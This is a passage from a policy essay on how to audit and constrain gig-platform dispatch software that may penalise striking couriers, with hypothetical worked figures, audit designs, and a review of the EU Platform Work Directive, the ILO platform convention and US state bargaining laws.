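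Company data would make the comparison much more reliable. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) used records that Lyft supplied to measure how an earnings guarantee and clearer pay information affected its drivers. The records included how often customers opened the app and requested rides, so the researchers could see changes in demand that drivers' own records would not show.

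The two kinds of absence also have to fall at similar times. Strikers tend to choose busy evenings, while people fall ill on any day of the week, and Foodinho's score gave extra weight to weekend dinners. If workers who missed the same Friday evening because of illness lost 1.6 offers an hour, only 0.4 offers an hour of the strikers' loss would be specific to the strike. Strikers who stayed online and refused jobs have to be compared with people who refused just as many jobs for other reasons.

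The groups also affect one another, so comparing them can overstate what the strikers lost. If the software takes one offer an hour from each of 100 strikers and divides these among 200 colleagues, each striker loses 1.0 offers an hour and each colleague gains 0.5, which makes the gap between them 1.5. *Causal Deepsets for Off-policy Evaluation under Spatial or Spatio-temporal Interferences* (2024) addresses a similar problem in ride-hailing, where a discount in one part of a city can affect trips elsewhere. Comparing the strikers with workers in another city would help if demand changed in the same way there.

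If couriers held a series of strikes on known dates, an audit could compare what a delivery app pays on strike days with what it pays on the days around them. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) made a similar comparison using the 2018 French railway strikes, which took place on two days in every five from April to June. Drivers who sell seats in their cars through an online platform sold about 50% more seats on strike days than on the days around them. For couriers, this method would tend to miss lasting penalties, because a penalty that continued for two weeks would also affect pay on the days between strikes and partly disappear from the comparison.

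### Volunteers, small samples and several apps

Workers who think an app has punished them are more likely to donate their data. Suppose 50 of 100 strikers lose two offers an hour and the other 50 lose none. Their average loss is one offer an hour, the same as for workers absent for other reasons. If 40 of the first 50 volunteer but only ten of the others do, the average loss among volunteers is 1.6, and the audit would show a strike penalty of 0.6 offers an hour that doesn't exist. Signing people up before the strike would largely avoid this, as long as they don't drop out afterwards.

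A small sample could also hide a real penalty. If the change in hourly offers has a standard deviation of 3, comparing 50 strikers with 50 other absent workers gives a margin of error of about 1.2. The estimated penalty of 1.0 could then easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the margin falls to about 0.6. An auditor would need about 140 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real penalty of 1.0.

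Few samples of donated data would contain that many strikers. If 1,000 of the UK's 100,000 or so Uber drivers went on strike, a random sample of 258 drivers would include two or three of them. Worker Info Exchange's volunteers are probably more likely to strike than the average driver, so a sample of them would include more strikers but be less typical of drivers as a whole.

Many workers also use more than one app. In the FareShare trial, 122 users linked 178 Uber and Lyft accounts. If a driver who made $800 a week on Uber starts earning $400 of that on Lyft after a strike, an audit of Uber's records alone will show a 50% loss of income. Measuring offers per hour online reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a driver with both apps open may be carrying a Lyft passenger when Uber sends an offer.

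Drivers who use several apps may also behave differently in other ways. *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2025) cites research in which they were less likely to log off during the pandemic than drivers who relied on one platform. An auditor should therefore ask for records from every app a worker uses, or at least compare workers who use the same number of apps.

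Outsiders can also test what companies say about their software. The delivery company Wolt says that its dispatch algorithm uses only couriers' locations and vehicle types, and no rating. AlgorithmWatch says in *Wolt* that it could not verify this, and quotes a Berlin courier who suspected that slower colleagues got fewer orders. If Wolt is right, two cyclists who wait at the same corner should get about the same number of offers over several weeks, even if one has just been on strike. A persistent difference would contradict the company's description, but finding the cause would require access to the software.

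### Replaying decisions with the strike removed

A company can rerun its dispatch software on past decisions after changing one part of the record. Suppose the log shows that two equally close couriers, one of whom had taken part in a strike, were available for a job worth $6. The striker had a predicted acceptance rate of 72%, so offering her the job had an expected value of $4.32. Her colleague's rate was 88%, which gave an expected value of $5.28, so he got the job. When the auditor removes the striker's 20 refusals during the strike, her rate returns to 90%, the expected value rises to $5.40, and the software gives her the job instead.

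Repeating this for every decision in the following week would show how often the strike changed who got an offer. The auditor would then do the same for couriers who had refused 20 jobs because of a broken bike. If removing those refusals changes just as many decisions, the software penalises refusals in general rather than singling out strikers.

Absences are harder to remove from the record than refusals. Foodinho's score, for example, included the number of deliveries in the last 28 days. Deleting a strike day would leave that number just as low, so the auditor would have to fill in the deliveries the rider would normally have made. Deliveroo's staff had something similar in the program that simulated attendance after an accident or a website failure.

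Large companies probably keep enough data for such tests. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiDi collected 44.3 million dispatch records in one small city in 38 days. It describes an addition to DiDi's live dispatcher that sorts drivers into groups by past behaviour, such as working hours, usual areas and cancellations. A language model writes a profile of each group, which helps predict whether a driver will accept or cancel a job. The sorting rules fit in a few kilobytes and people can read them, so an auditor could check whether drivers moved to a different group after a strike. It would be harder to work out how much the new group affected their offers, because the profile goes into a neural network along with other data.

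Replay is most reliable for one decision at a time. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) explains that sending a different driver to a request changes where that driver ends up and which requests come next. If the striker had got the $6 job, she might have finished across town and missed the next three. The log can't show what would have happened in that case, so replay can count changed offers but not add up a week's lost income.

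### Simulated log-offs

An auditor needs a simulator to follow those later consequences. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* used an internal DiDi simulator to compare dispatch methods on real data from three cities over three days. Adding artificial log-offs would not be a large step. The auditor could take the same 60 of 100 drivers offline, once in a storm and once in a log-off, keep everything else equal, and see whether pay rises by the same amount.

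The auditor could then repeat the log-off with the same drivers several times and retrain the system between runs. A learned response should appear or grow as the data accumulate, while a fixed formula would produce the same response every time.

Simulation also helps with the shortage of real strikes. *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026) presents free software that lets researchers swap the dispatch method and the reward. The software simulates an hour with thousands of vehicles in less than a minute. At that speed, the 1,800 eight-hour log-offs from the earlier calculation would take about ten days instead of 35 years.

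But the simulated vehicles carry out whatever orders they receive. An auditor would have to add drivers who can refuse jobs, join a log-off or return for a bonus, and the result would depend on how the auditor assumes they behave. If the auditor assumes that a $20 bonus ends most strikes, a capable learning system will probably learn to pay it. This would show what the system can learn from such drivers, but not whether real drivers behave that way.

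Even a company's own simulator can be inaccurate. The simulator in *Causal Deepsets*, built from a ride-hailing company's data, moves idle drivers as they moved in the past, but they might go elsewhere during a strike. Lyu and colleagues found that their driver profiles increased the value of completed trips by up to 4.35% in simulation, but by only 0.47% in a 14-day live test in one city. The simulation got the direction of the change right, which may be enough to detect a strike response but not to measure its size.

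Outsiders have less data to work with. In *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets*, Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues (2025) simulated the effects of a minimum wage, with and without lockouts by the platform, and noted that platforms don't disclose the relevant data. Outsiders can use a simulator to build a dispatch system that learns to break strikes, but they can't tell whether a company has built the same system.

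### Changing the horizon and the inputs

If a system offers a $20 bonus during a log-off because the bonus prevents a raise next month, the bonus should disappear when engineers retrain the system to consider only the current hour. If the bonus remains, either it pays for itself within that hour or something other than the system's planning horizon is responsible.

However, a short horizon doesn't always prevent long-term behaviour. Krueger and colleagues also tested a single Q-learner in the same game, with γ again set to 0 but without the selection of the best learners that had produced long-term behaviour in their other experiments. In three of five runs, it still chose "cooperate" 80% to 90% of the time, even though that action lowers the immediate reward.

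The learner had treated a correlation between its action and its reward as an effect of that action. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the time before and was receiving the benefit of that earlier choice. Cooperating therefore tended to come with a reward of 0, and defecting with −0.5. A dispatch system could make the same error if it paid large bonuses for several hours in a row and only the first hour's bonus brought drivers back.

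A negative result is not conclusive either, because a system may fail to learn a profitable strategy through too little training, too small a model or bad luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore used very simple tests, in which a learner that could detect the incentive would almost certainly act on it. An auditor could do the same with a simulated town of ten drivers and a bonus that always ends the strike. If the company's learning method doesn't learn to use the bonus even there, it is unlikely to have done so in a real city. If it does, the auditor has a reason to look further.

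An auditor can test where a penalty comes from by changing the software's inputs. If strikers get as many offers as their colleagues once the auditor removes past refusals from the data, the refusals were probably responsible. If the gap remains, the software may be using something else that most strikers have in common, such as their neighbourhood or usual working hours. The auditor can remove these too, but the forecasts will become less accurate for everyone.

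### Human changes in the records

Companies usually keep a log of changes to their software and settings. In the earlier example, pay rose by $8 a trip during a log-off, and scarcity pricing explained only $3. A log entry showing that an operations manager added $5 at 16:40 would account for the rest. A message from the same afternoon might explain why. The auditor should also look for blocked accounts, new bonus budgets and software versions installed soon after the strike.

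Managers may have acted against a strike even if the log of changes to the dispatch software shows no sign of it. iFood's covert campaign ran through marketing agencies, and the Brazilian contractor that suspended three strikers already controlled their accounts, so neither action would necessarily appear as a change to the software. A manager could also hide a response to a strike by raising the budget for all Friday evenings and giving the weather as the reason. Auditors would therefore also need to interview staff and read their messages, which is possible only if the company has kept the messages.

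### Why a strike-specific effect may not be learned

Even if all these comparisons confirm that strikers lost one more offer an hour than similar workers with similar absences, they would not show that the software learned to penalise strikers. A manager could have lowered the strikers' priority, or an engineer could have written a rule that penalises anyone who logs off within five minutes of 50 others. That rule would affect almost nobody except strikers.

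The strikers' behavior may also have changed. Someone who has just campaigned for better pay may refuse more low-paid jobs the following week, which would again lower the acceptance forecast. Even a fixed rule can produce a gap during a campaign of refusals, as it does in the model by Sigg and colleagues.

If the records and the couriers' behaviour rule out these possibilities, the company can retrain the model without the strike days. Suppose the gap then shrinks from 1.0 offers an hour to 0.1. The other 0.9 would be a response the model learned from the strike data. But the model may have learned only that people who strike once are likely to refuse jobs again.

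To show that the system learned to break strikes because it was rewarded for doing so, the company would have to put the strike days back in the training data and change the reward. It could give the system the same credit whether or not the log-off ended early. If the response then disappears, ending the log-off was probably part of the reason for it. The company would need to repeat the training many times, because with only a few strikes in the data, the response could appear in one run and not the next.

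## How such responses could be constrained

Anyone who wants to stop a dispatch system from weakening strikes has to choose which causes to tackle, because a measure that addresses one may not affect another. Excusing missed shifts can protect couriers' scores, but limiting the bonuses that managers order requires a separate rule, such as a cap.

| Measure | Explanations it addresses | What it leaves in place |
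|---|---|---|
| Leave strike periods out of scores | Blind rules | Bonuses during the strike |
| Leave strike periods out of training data | Learned optimisation | Anything learned from ordinary shortages |
| Set bonuses only for whole regions | Learned optimisation, managers who target individuals | Bonuses for a whole district on strike |
| Shorten the horizon | Learned optimisation | Bonuses that pay for themselves at once |
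| Cap bonuses | Managerial decisions, learned optimisation, scarcity pricing if the cap is low | Fewer offers after the strike |
| Match strikers' later offers to those of comparable workers | Blind rules, learned optimisation, managerial decisions | Anything that happens during the strike |

### Scores and training data

Suppose two riders have each attended 8 of their last 10 booked sessions, and a strike then covers two more. The rider who works both rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%, and the striker falls to 8 out of 12, or 67%. If the company ignores the two sessions only for the striker, she stays at 80%, but her colleague still overtakes her. In a ranking like Deliveroo's, she could then miss out on a better booking time. To prevent this, the company has to drop the two sessions for everyone, including those who worked.

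An acceptance model can learn from past strikes in its training data, and it also takes each courier's recent refusals as an input. To keep strikes from affecting its forecasts, engineers have to remove strike-day refusals from both. If they remove them only from the training data, a courier who refused 20 jobs during a strike will still have those refusals counted the next morning, when the model forecasts a 72% chance that she will accept a job.

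Even if a company removes the data on strikes, the dispatch system will have learned from rainy Fridays that an extra $5 brings drivers out, and it will offer the same $5 during a strike. Auditors also need the strike data, so the company could keep them in a separate archive that the dispatch system can't use.

### Regions, horizons and caps

In the hypothetical town, the company gains $210 an hour by paying a $5 bonus to the 30 drivers who return from a log-off. If it has to pay the bonus to every driver who is online, it gains $10. A rule that allows only regional bonuses would therefore remove most of the profit from paying strikers to come back. DiDi's order bonuses show that a company can run such a system.

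Regional bonuses could still target drivers almost individually if the regions were too small, such as a zone covering one pickup hub with 40 drivers. Grouping workers by behaviour would defeat the purpose entirely. In Meituan's simulation, five groups of riders achieved nearly all the benefit of individual plans, so a company could obey a ban on individual bonuses and still target people who returned to work early in past strikes. The regions therefore have to be geographic and large. Dispatch can't be regional, because each order has to go to a particular worker. The equivalent rule for dispatch would limit the algorithm's inputs to things like location and vehicle type.

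A shorter horizon helps only if a system would otherwise lose money tonight to prevent a raise later. DiDi and Lyft could easily accept such a limit because their dispatchers already have short horizons. But Krueger and colleagues found that selecting the best of many short-sighted learners can bring back long-term behaviour. Engineers who compare versions over a month should therefore exclude strike days, although a raise that follows a strike would still affect the remaining days.

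Removing labour costs from the reward would have much the same effect, because raising pay would no longer lower the reward. The system would need a fixed bonus budget, since nothing in the reward would limit its spending.

A cap is easier to check from outside. Each returning driver in the town brings in $12 an hour, so a $12 cap would allow the $5 bonus but rule out the $20 one, which makes sense only as a way to avoid a raise. A better cap might follow the usual formula. If a storm that removes 60% of drivers adds $3 a trip, a strike of the same size could add at most $3. This would still allow scarcity pricing but stop managers or a learned policy from adding more, provided the cap also applies to manual changes. Companies could still get around it, for instance by raising pay for the whole week or waiving fees.

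### Equal offers after a strike

The measures so far restrict what the system may do. A constraint on outcomes would require strikers to get about as many offers afterwards as similar workers who did not strike:

−ε ≤ E[Y | S = 1, X = x] − E[Y | S = 0, X = x] ≤ ε, for every x

Y is the number of job offers a courier gets per hour online in, say, the four weeks after the strike. S is 1 for couriers who took part and 0 for the rest. X is the set of characteristics on which couriers are matched, such as zone, vehicle and usual hours, and x is any one combination of these. E[ ] is the average within a group, and ε is the largest gap the rule allows. The company would have to pass the same test for pay per job, because otherwise it could send strikers as many offers but lower-paid ones.

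A blind rule passes or fails the test depending on whether X includes what couriers did during the strike. If it does, the test compares a striker who refused 20 jobs with a courier who refused 20 because of a broken bike. Both have a forecast of 72% and get equally few offers, so the blind rule passes. If X stops the day before the strike, the test compares the striker with a colleague who had the same record that day but kept working, and the blind rule fails.

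Choosing the comparison group is therefore partly a decision about what strikers are owed. In the audit example, strikers received 4.0 offers an hour, people absent for other reasons received 5.0, and people who were never absent received 5.5. Raising strikers to 5.0 would treat a strike like any other absence, while raising them to 5.5 would treat them as if they had never been absent.

A company could enforce the constraint by adding a credit to strikers' scores when it assigns jobs. In the earlier example of a $6 job, a credit of $1.08 would put the striker level with her colleague. The software would raise the credit while the gap exceeded ε and lower it as the gap closed. The credit would make customers wait longer if strikers do refuse more jobs after a strike.

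The constraint's main advantage is that it applies whatever caused the gap, so nobody has to prove intent or find the mechanism. But it works poorly for small strikes. If hourly offers vary as much as in the audit example, each group would need about 1,100 couriers before chance gaps usually stayed within a tolerance of 0.25 offers, so a platform could break the rule by chance if only 50 couriers went on strike.

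### Knowing who went on strike

To give strikers a credit, the software needs a list of who they are. A hostile manager would want that list, and it would also give a learning system the one variable it has so far lacked, so the protection could make it easier to undermine strikes.

Excusing everyone who was absent during a declared strike period would protect strikers' scores without requiring a list of who went on strike. Suppose 100 riders are booked for Friday evening, 40 strike and ten are away for other reasons. If strikers have to declare themselves to keep their scores, perhaps ten of the 40 will be too afraid to do so. Excusing all absences would protect all 40 strikers, though it would also excuse the ten riders who were away for other reasons.

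| Rule | Strikers who lose points | Other absent riders excused | Strikers' names given to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Strikers declare themselves | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Everyone absent is excused | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Ten undeserved excuses seem a minor drawback. Zomato similarly waived penalties for refusing orders on New Year's Eve, reportedly whatever the courier's reason. An exemption would need to cover refusals too, or it would protect only strikers who go offline.

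The exemption doesn't make strikers anonymous, however. The company still knows which 50 riders were missing, and a manager who assumed they were all on strike would be right in about 80% of cases. The exemption only means that nobody has to confirm the guess, so it needs a separate rule against using strike-day absences for anything else.

Someone also has to declare the strike period. If the union must do this beforehand, the company has time to find replacements, which the Bologna judge noted about shifts cancelled a day ahead. The union could instead declare the period afterwards, as long as the company corrects the scores before the next round of bookings. There would have to be some limit, because a union could abuse this by declaring a strike every Friday.

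Many log-offs are not organised by a union, and for those the exemption could start automatically when absences are unusually high. If 10% of booked riders normally fail to turn up, the company could ignore any session with more than 25% absent when ranking riders. This rule requires only a count of absences, and it would also excuse riders who miss a session because of a flood. But a strike by ten of the 100 riders would raise absences to only about 20% and get no protection, even though a ranking harms small strikes most.

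The equal-offers rule requires names, but the company does not have to hold them. A union could give its list, and the company its records of offers, to a regulator or independent auditor, who would report only the average gap. Results for very small groups would have to be withheld, because a figure for the three strikers at one hub would nearly identify them.

### The pay of those who work

Limiting strike-day pay takes money from drivers who have done nothing wrong. In the town, scarcity pricing gives each of the 40 drivers who keep working an extra $6 an hour. Freezing pay at its normal level would cost each of them $48 over an eight-hour strike, or $1,920 in total. Some of them may need the money for rent, disagree with the strike or not know about it. It also seems odd for a union that wants higher pay to demand that a company pay less.

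One reply is that the limit need not reduce ordinary scarcity pay. A cap based on the usual formula would still allow the $48 and remove only what the company adds because of the strike.

Another is that such a bonus also affects drivers who don't accept it. The $20 bonus in the earlier example pays the 30 returning drivers a total of $600 for an hour's work. It also cuts the chance of a raise worth $20,000 by five percentage points, which costs the town's 100 drivers $1,000 on average, or $10 each. On average, each of the 30 who return gains $10 overall, while each of the other 70 loses $10.

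That answer depends on the five-point figure, which is invented and which nobody has measured for a real strike. If a strike is going to fail anyway, a cap only takes money from those who work. A driver who plans to quit next month also has little reason to care about a raise. There is a reasonable case for removing a bonus that exists only because of a strike, but a much weaker one for freezing all pay on strike days.

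### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The most detailed law on these questions is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It is best known for presuming that people are employees if a platform directs and controls their work. Its chapter on algorithmic management is more relevant here, and most of that chapter's rules on personal data also protect the self-employed.

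Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to "process personal data to predict the exercise of fundamental rights", including collective bargaining and action. It also bars them from using such systems to infer trade union membership, process data on private conversations, or collect data on people who are neither working nor offering to work. A list of people who joined a union's strike is close to a list of its members, which is another reason to prefer the blanket exemption. The preamble adds that platforms can't rely on workers' consent, given the imbalance of power, so a form on which strikers volunteer their names would be legally doubtful.

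Under Article 9, companies must tell workers which main parameters their automated systems use, how much each counts, and how a worker's behaviour influences decisions. Workers' representatives are entitled to a detailed version before a system is introduced, before changes that affect working conditions, and whenever they ask. These disclosures would expose most blind rules, but they would reveal less about a neural network, in which the effect of one refusal may depend on everything else in the record.

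Articles 10 and 11 require human oversight. At least every two years, companies must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect people. The staff responsible must have the authority to override the software. Only a human may restrict, suspend or close an account, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision. For the most serious decisions, they can also demand a review and get a written answer within two weeks.

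The preamble's definition of restricting an account includes limiting access to work assignments. A courier who gets a third fewer offers after a strike could therefore argue that the software has restricted her account and that a person should have made that decision. The company would probably answer that it ranks couriers for every order, so some will always rank below others. The argument looks stronger for a courier who drops below a fixed threshold and gets no offers at all.

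Companies must also consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives if the cost is proportionate. Self-employed couriers don't have this right to consultation, but their representatives can obtain the information on how the systems use personal data. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, including confidential material, which would give an auditor much of the information that outsiders now lack.

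Fines for breaking the data rules can reach the maximum under EU data protection law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Whether an availability forecast breaches the ban

Companies forecast which workers will be online, and some of those who stay offline are on strike. Whether Article 7 covers such a forecast depends on how courts read the words "to predict".

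Suppose one Friday in four has a strike, and a courier works 90% of ordinary Fridays but only 30% of strike Fridays. A model without data on when strikes occur will forecast a 75% chance that she works on any given Friday. The forecast reflects her absences during strikes, but it is a prediction of attendance, and it would be the same for a courier who misses a quarter of her Fridays to look after a child. If the ban covers only systems whose purpose is to predict collective action, this forecast is probably lawful.

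Now suppose engineers add a column that marks announced strikes. The model forecasts a 90% chance that a courier will work next Friday, and a 30% chance for the Friday after, when the union has called a strike. For a colleague who always works through strikes, it forecasts 90% on both Fridays. The difference between the two couriers on the second Friday is a prediction of who will strike, even if the company calls it something else, and it's hard to see how Article 7 could allow it.

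Many real systems may fall between these two cases. A model without the extra column could still learn that certain couriers tend to log off together, and lower its forecasts for them once the first few have gone, even though nobody designed it to predict strikes. A court might accept such a forecast if it considers the software's purpose, but reject it if it considers what the software does. One practical test would be to compare the model's forecasts for past strike days with its forecasts for equally severe storms. If it distinguishes strikers from their colleagues only on the strike days, it is working as a strike predictor.

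The same problem arises with software that estimates which drivers would return to work for a bonus. A prediction that a driver will abandon a strike for $5 is also a prediction about collective action. But if the estimate is based entirely on data from evenings without a strike, the company can say it predicts only how drivers respond to money.

The ban in Article 7 covers personal data, so a company may still forecast turnout from a union's announcement and the totals from earlier strikes, and use that forecast to plan a citywide bonus.

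### Responses that nobody intended, under the directive

Parts of the European Union directive apply regardless of intent. If the two-yearly evaluation finds that automated decisions have infringed somebody's rights, the company must take steps to prevent a repetition, and if necessary change the system or stop using it. These rules could catch a learned response that the company's engineers didn't expect. But the directive doesn't require the evaluation to compare strikers with anyone, and a check every two years can easily miss a penalty that lasts two weeks.

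No article of the directive directly prohibits giving strikers fewer offers. The rules against retaliation protect people who complain or use their rights under the directive, and striking is not among those rights. Strikers would still have to rely on national law, as the unions did in Bologna. The directive also does little about the other explanations. It doesn't limit surge pricing, and a manager who raises everyone's pay after reading about a strike in the newspaper hasn't used personal data to predict anything.

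### Which countries met the deadline

A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law. Until they do, a courier generally can't rely on it against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four of the 27 member states missed it. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive.

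A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted three states, not including Lithuania, and reported that eight countries, among them Germany and Denmark, had not published even a draft. The upper house of Germany's parliament had recently called on the government to produce one, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

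EU governments that are late in transposing a directive can be fined. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a directive on whistleblowers. Regulators also have some powers already. In August 2026, Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands had not transposed the directive on platform work. That fine concerned lost accounts, not strikes.

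### The International Labour Organization's convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, finished negotiating its first binding standard on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), on 12 June 2026. De Stefano (2026) records in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that it passed by 406 votes to eight, with 36 abstentions. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force before June 2027.

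The convention covers employees and the self-employed. Governments that ratify it must ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly, in line with fundamental rights such as freedom of association. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that reduce their access to work, even if no one intended the reduction. Platforms may not suspend or deactivate accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

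De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, reads Article 16 of the convention as barring platforms from using personal data to identify organisers or predict who is likely to organise. The convention does not explicitly ban predicting collective action, but Article 16 prohibits platforms from reusing personal data in ways that conflict with workers' rights under the convention.

De Stefano also argues that "suspension" in Article 17 can include shadow bans and algorithmic downgrading, although the article doesn't mention them. On that reading, the convention would cover a drop in offers after a strike. But a platform could reply that a rule has no unlawful ground if it treats all absences the same, whatever the reason.

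Article 14, on responsible use, seems a better basis for tackling unintended effects. De Stefano takes it to require "decent work by design", meaning that companies must build respect for freedom of association into their systems from the start. A company that never checked how its score affected strikers would have trouble meeting that standard.

De Stefano's readings are generous, and he discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the talks. Employers' and workers' spokespersons settled Articles 14, 15 and 17 behind closed doors, so there is little record of what the negotiators meant. The ILO convention also leaves most of the detail to "appropriate measures" by each government and requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

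### Bargaining laws in American states

In the United States, federal law protects employees' right to organise, but ride-hailing companies generally treat drivers as contractors. *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that California, Illinois and Massachusetts have passed laws that let drivers unionise without becoming employees. Voters approved the Massachusetts law, and in May 2026 the state became the first to certify such a union. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) identifies the union as the App Drivers Union.

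The union was still negotiating its first contract in November, when thousands of drivers rallied in Boston (CBS News, *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections*, 2026). California's labour board certified a union for Uber and Lyft drivers in September (Slashdot, *California's Gig Drivers Just Secured Collective Bargaining Power with Newly Certified Union*, 2026).

It is unclear whether any of the three state laws covers a response that nobody intended. Retaliation claims usually depend on why a company acted, and a driver who loses offers because of an acceptance forecast would have no company motive to cite.

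A union could negotiate a contract with a blanket exemption for absences and refusals on strike days, a cap on strike-day bonuses, or an outside audit to check that strikers' offers stay within an agreed margin of their colleagues'. The terms could make a breach depend only on measured figures. If Uber and Lyft both signed, the auditor could follow drivers who switch between the two apps, which neither company's records allow on their own.
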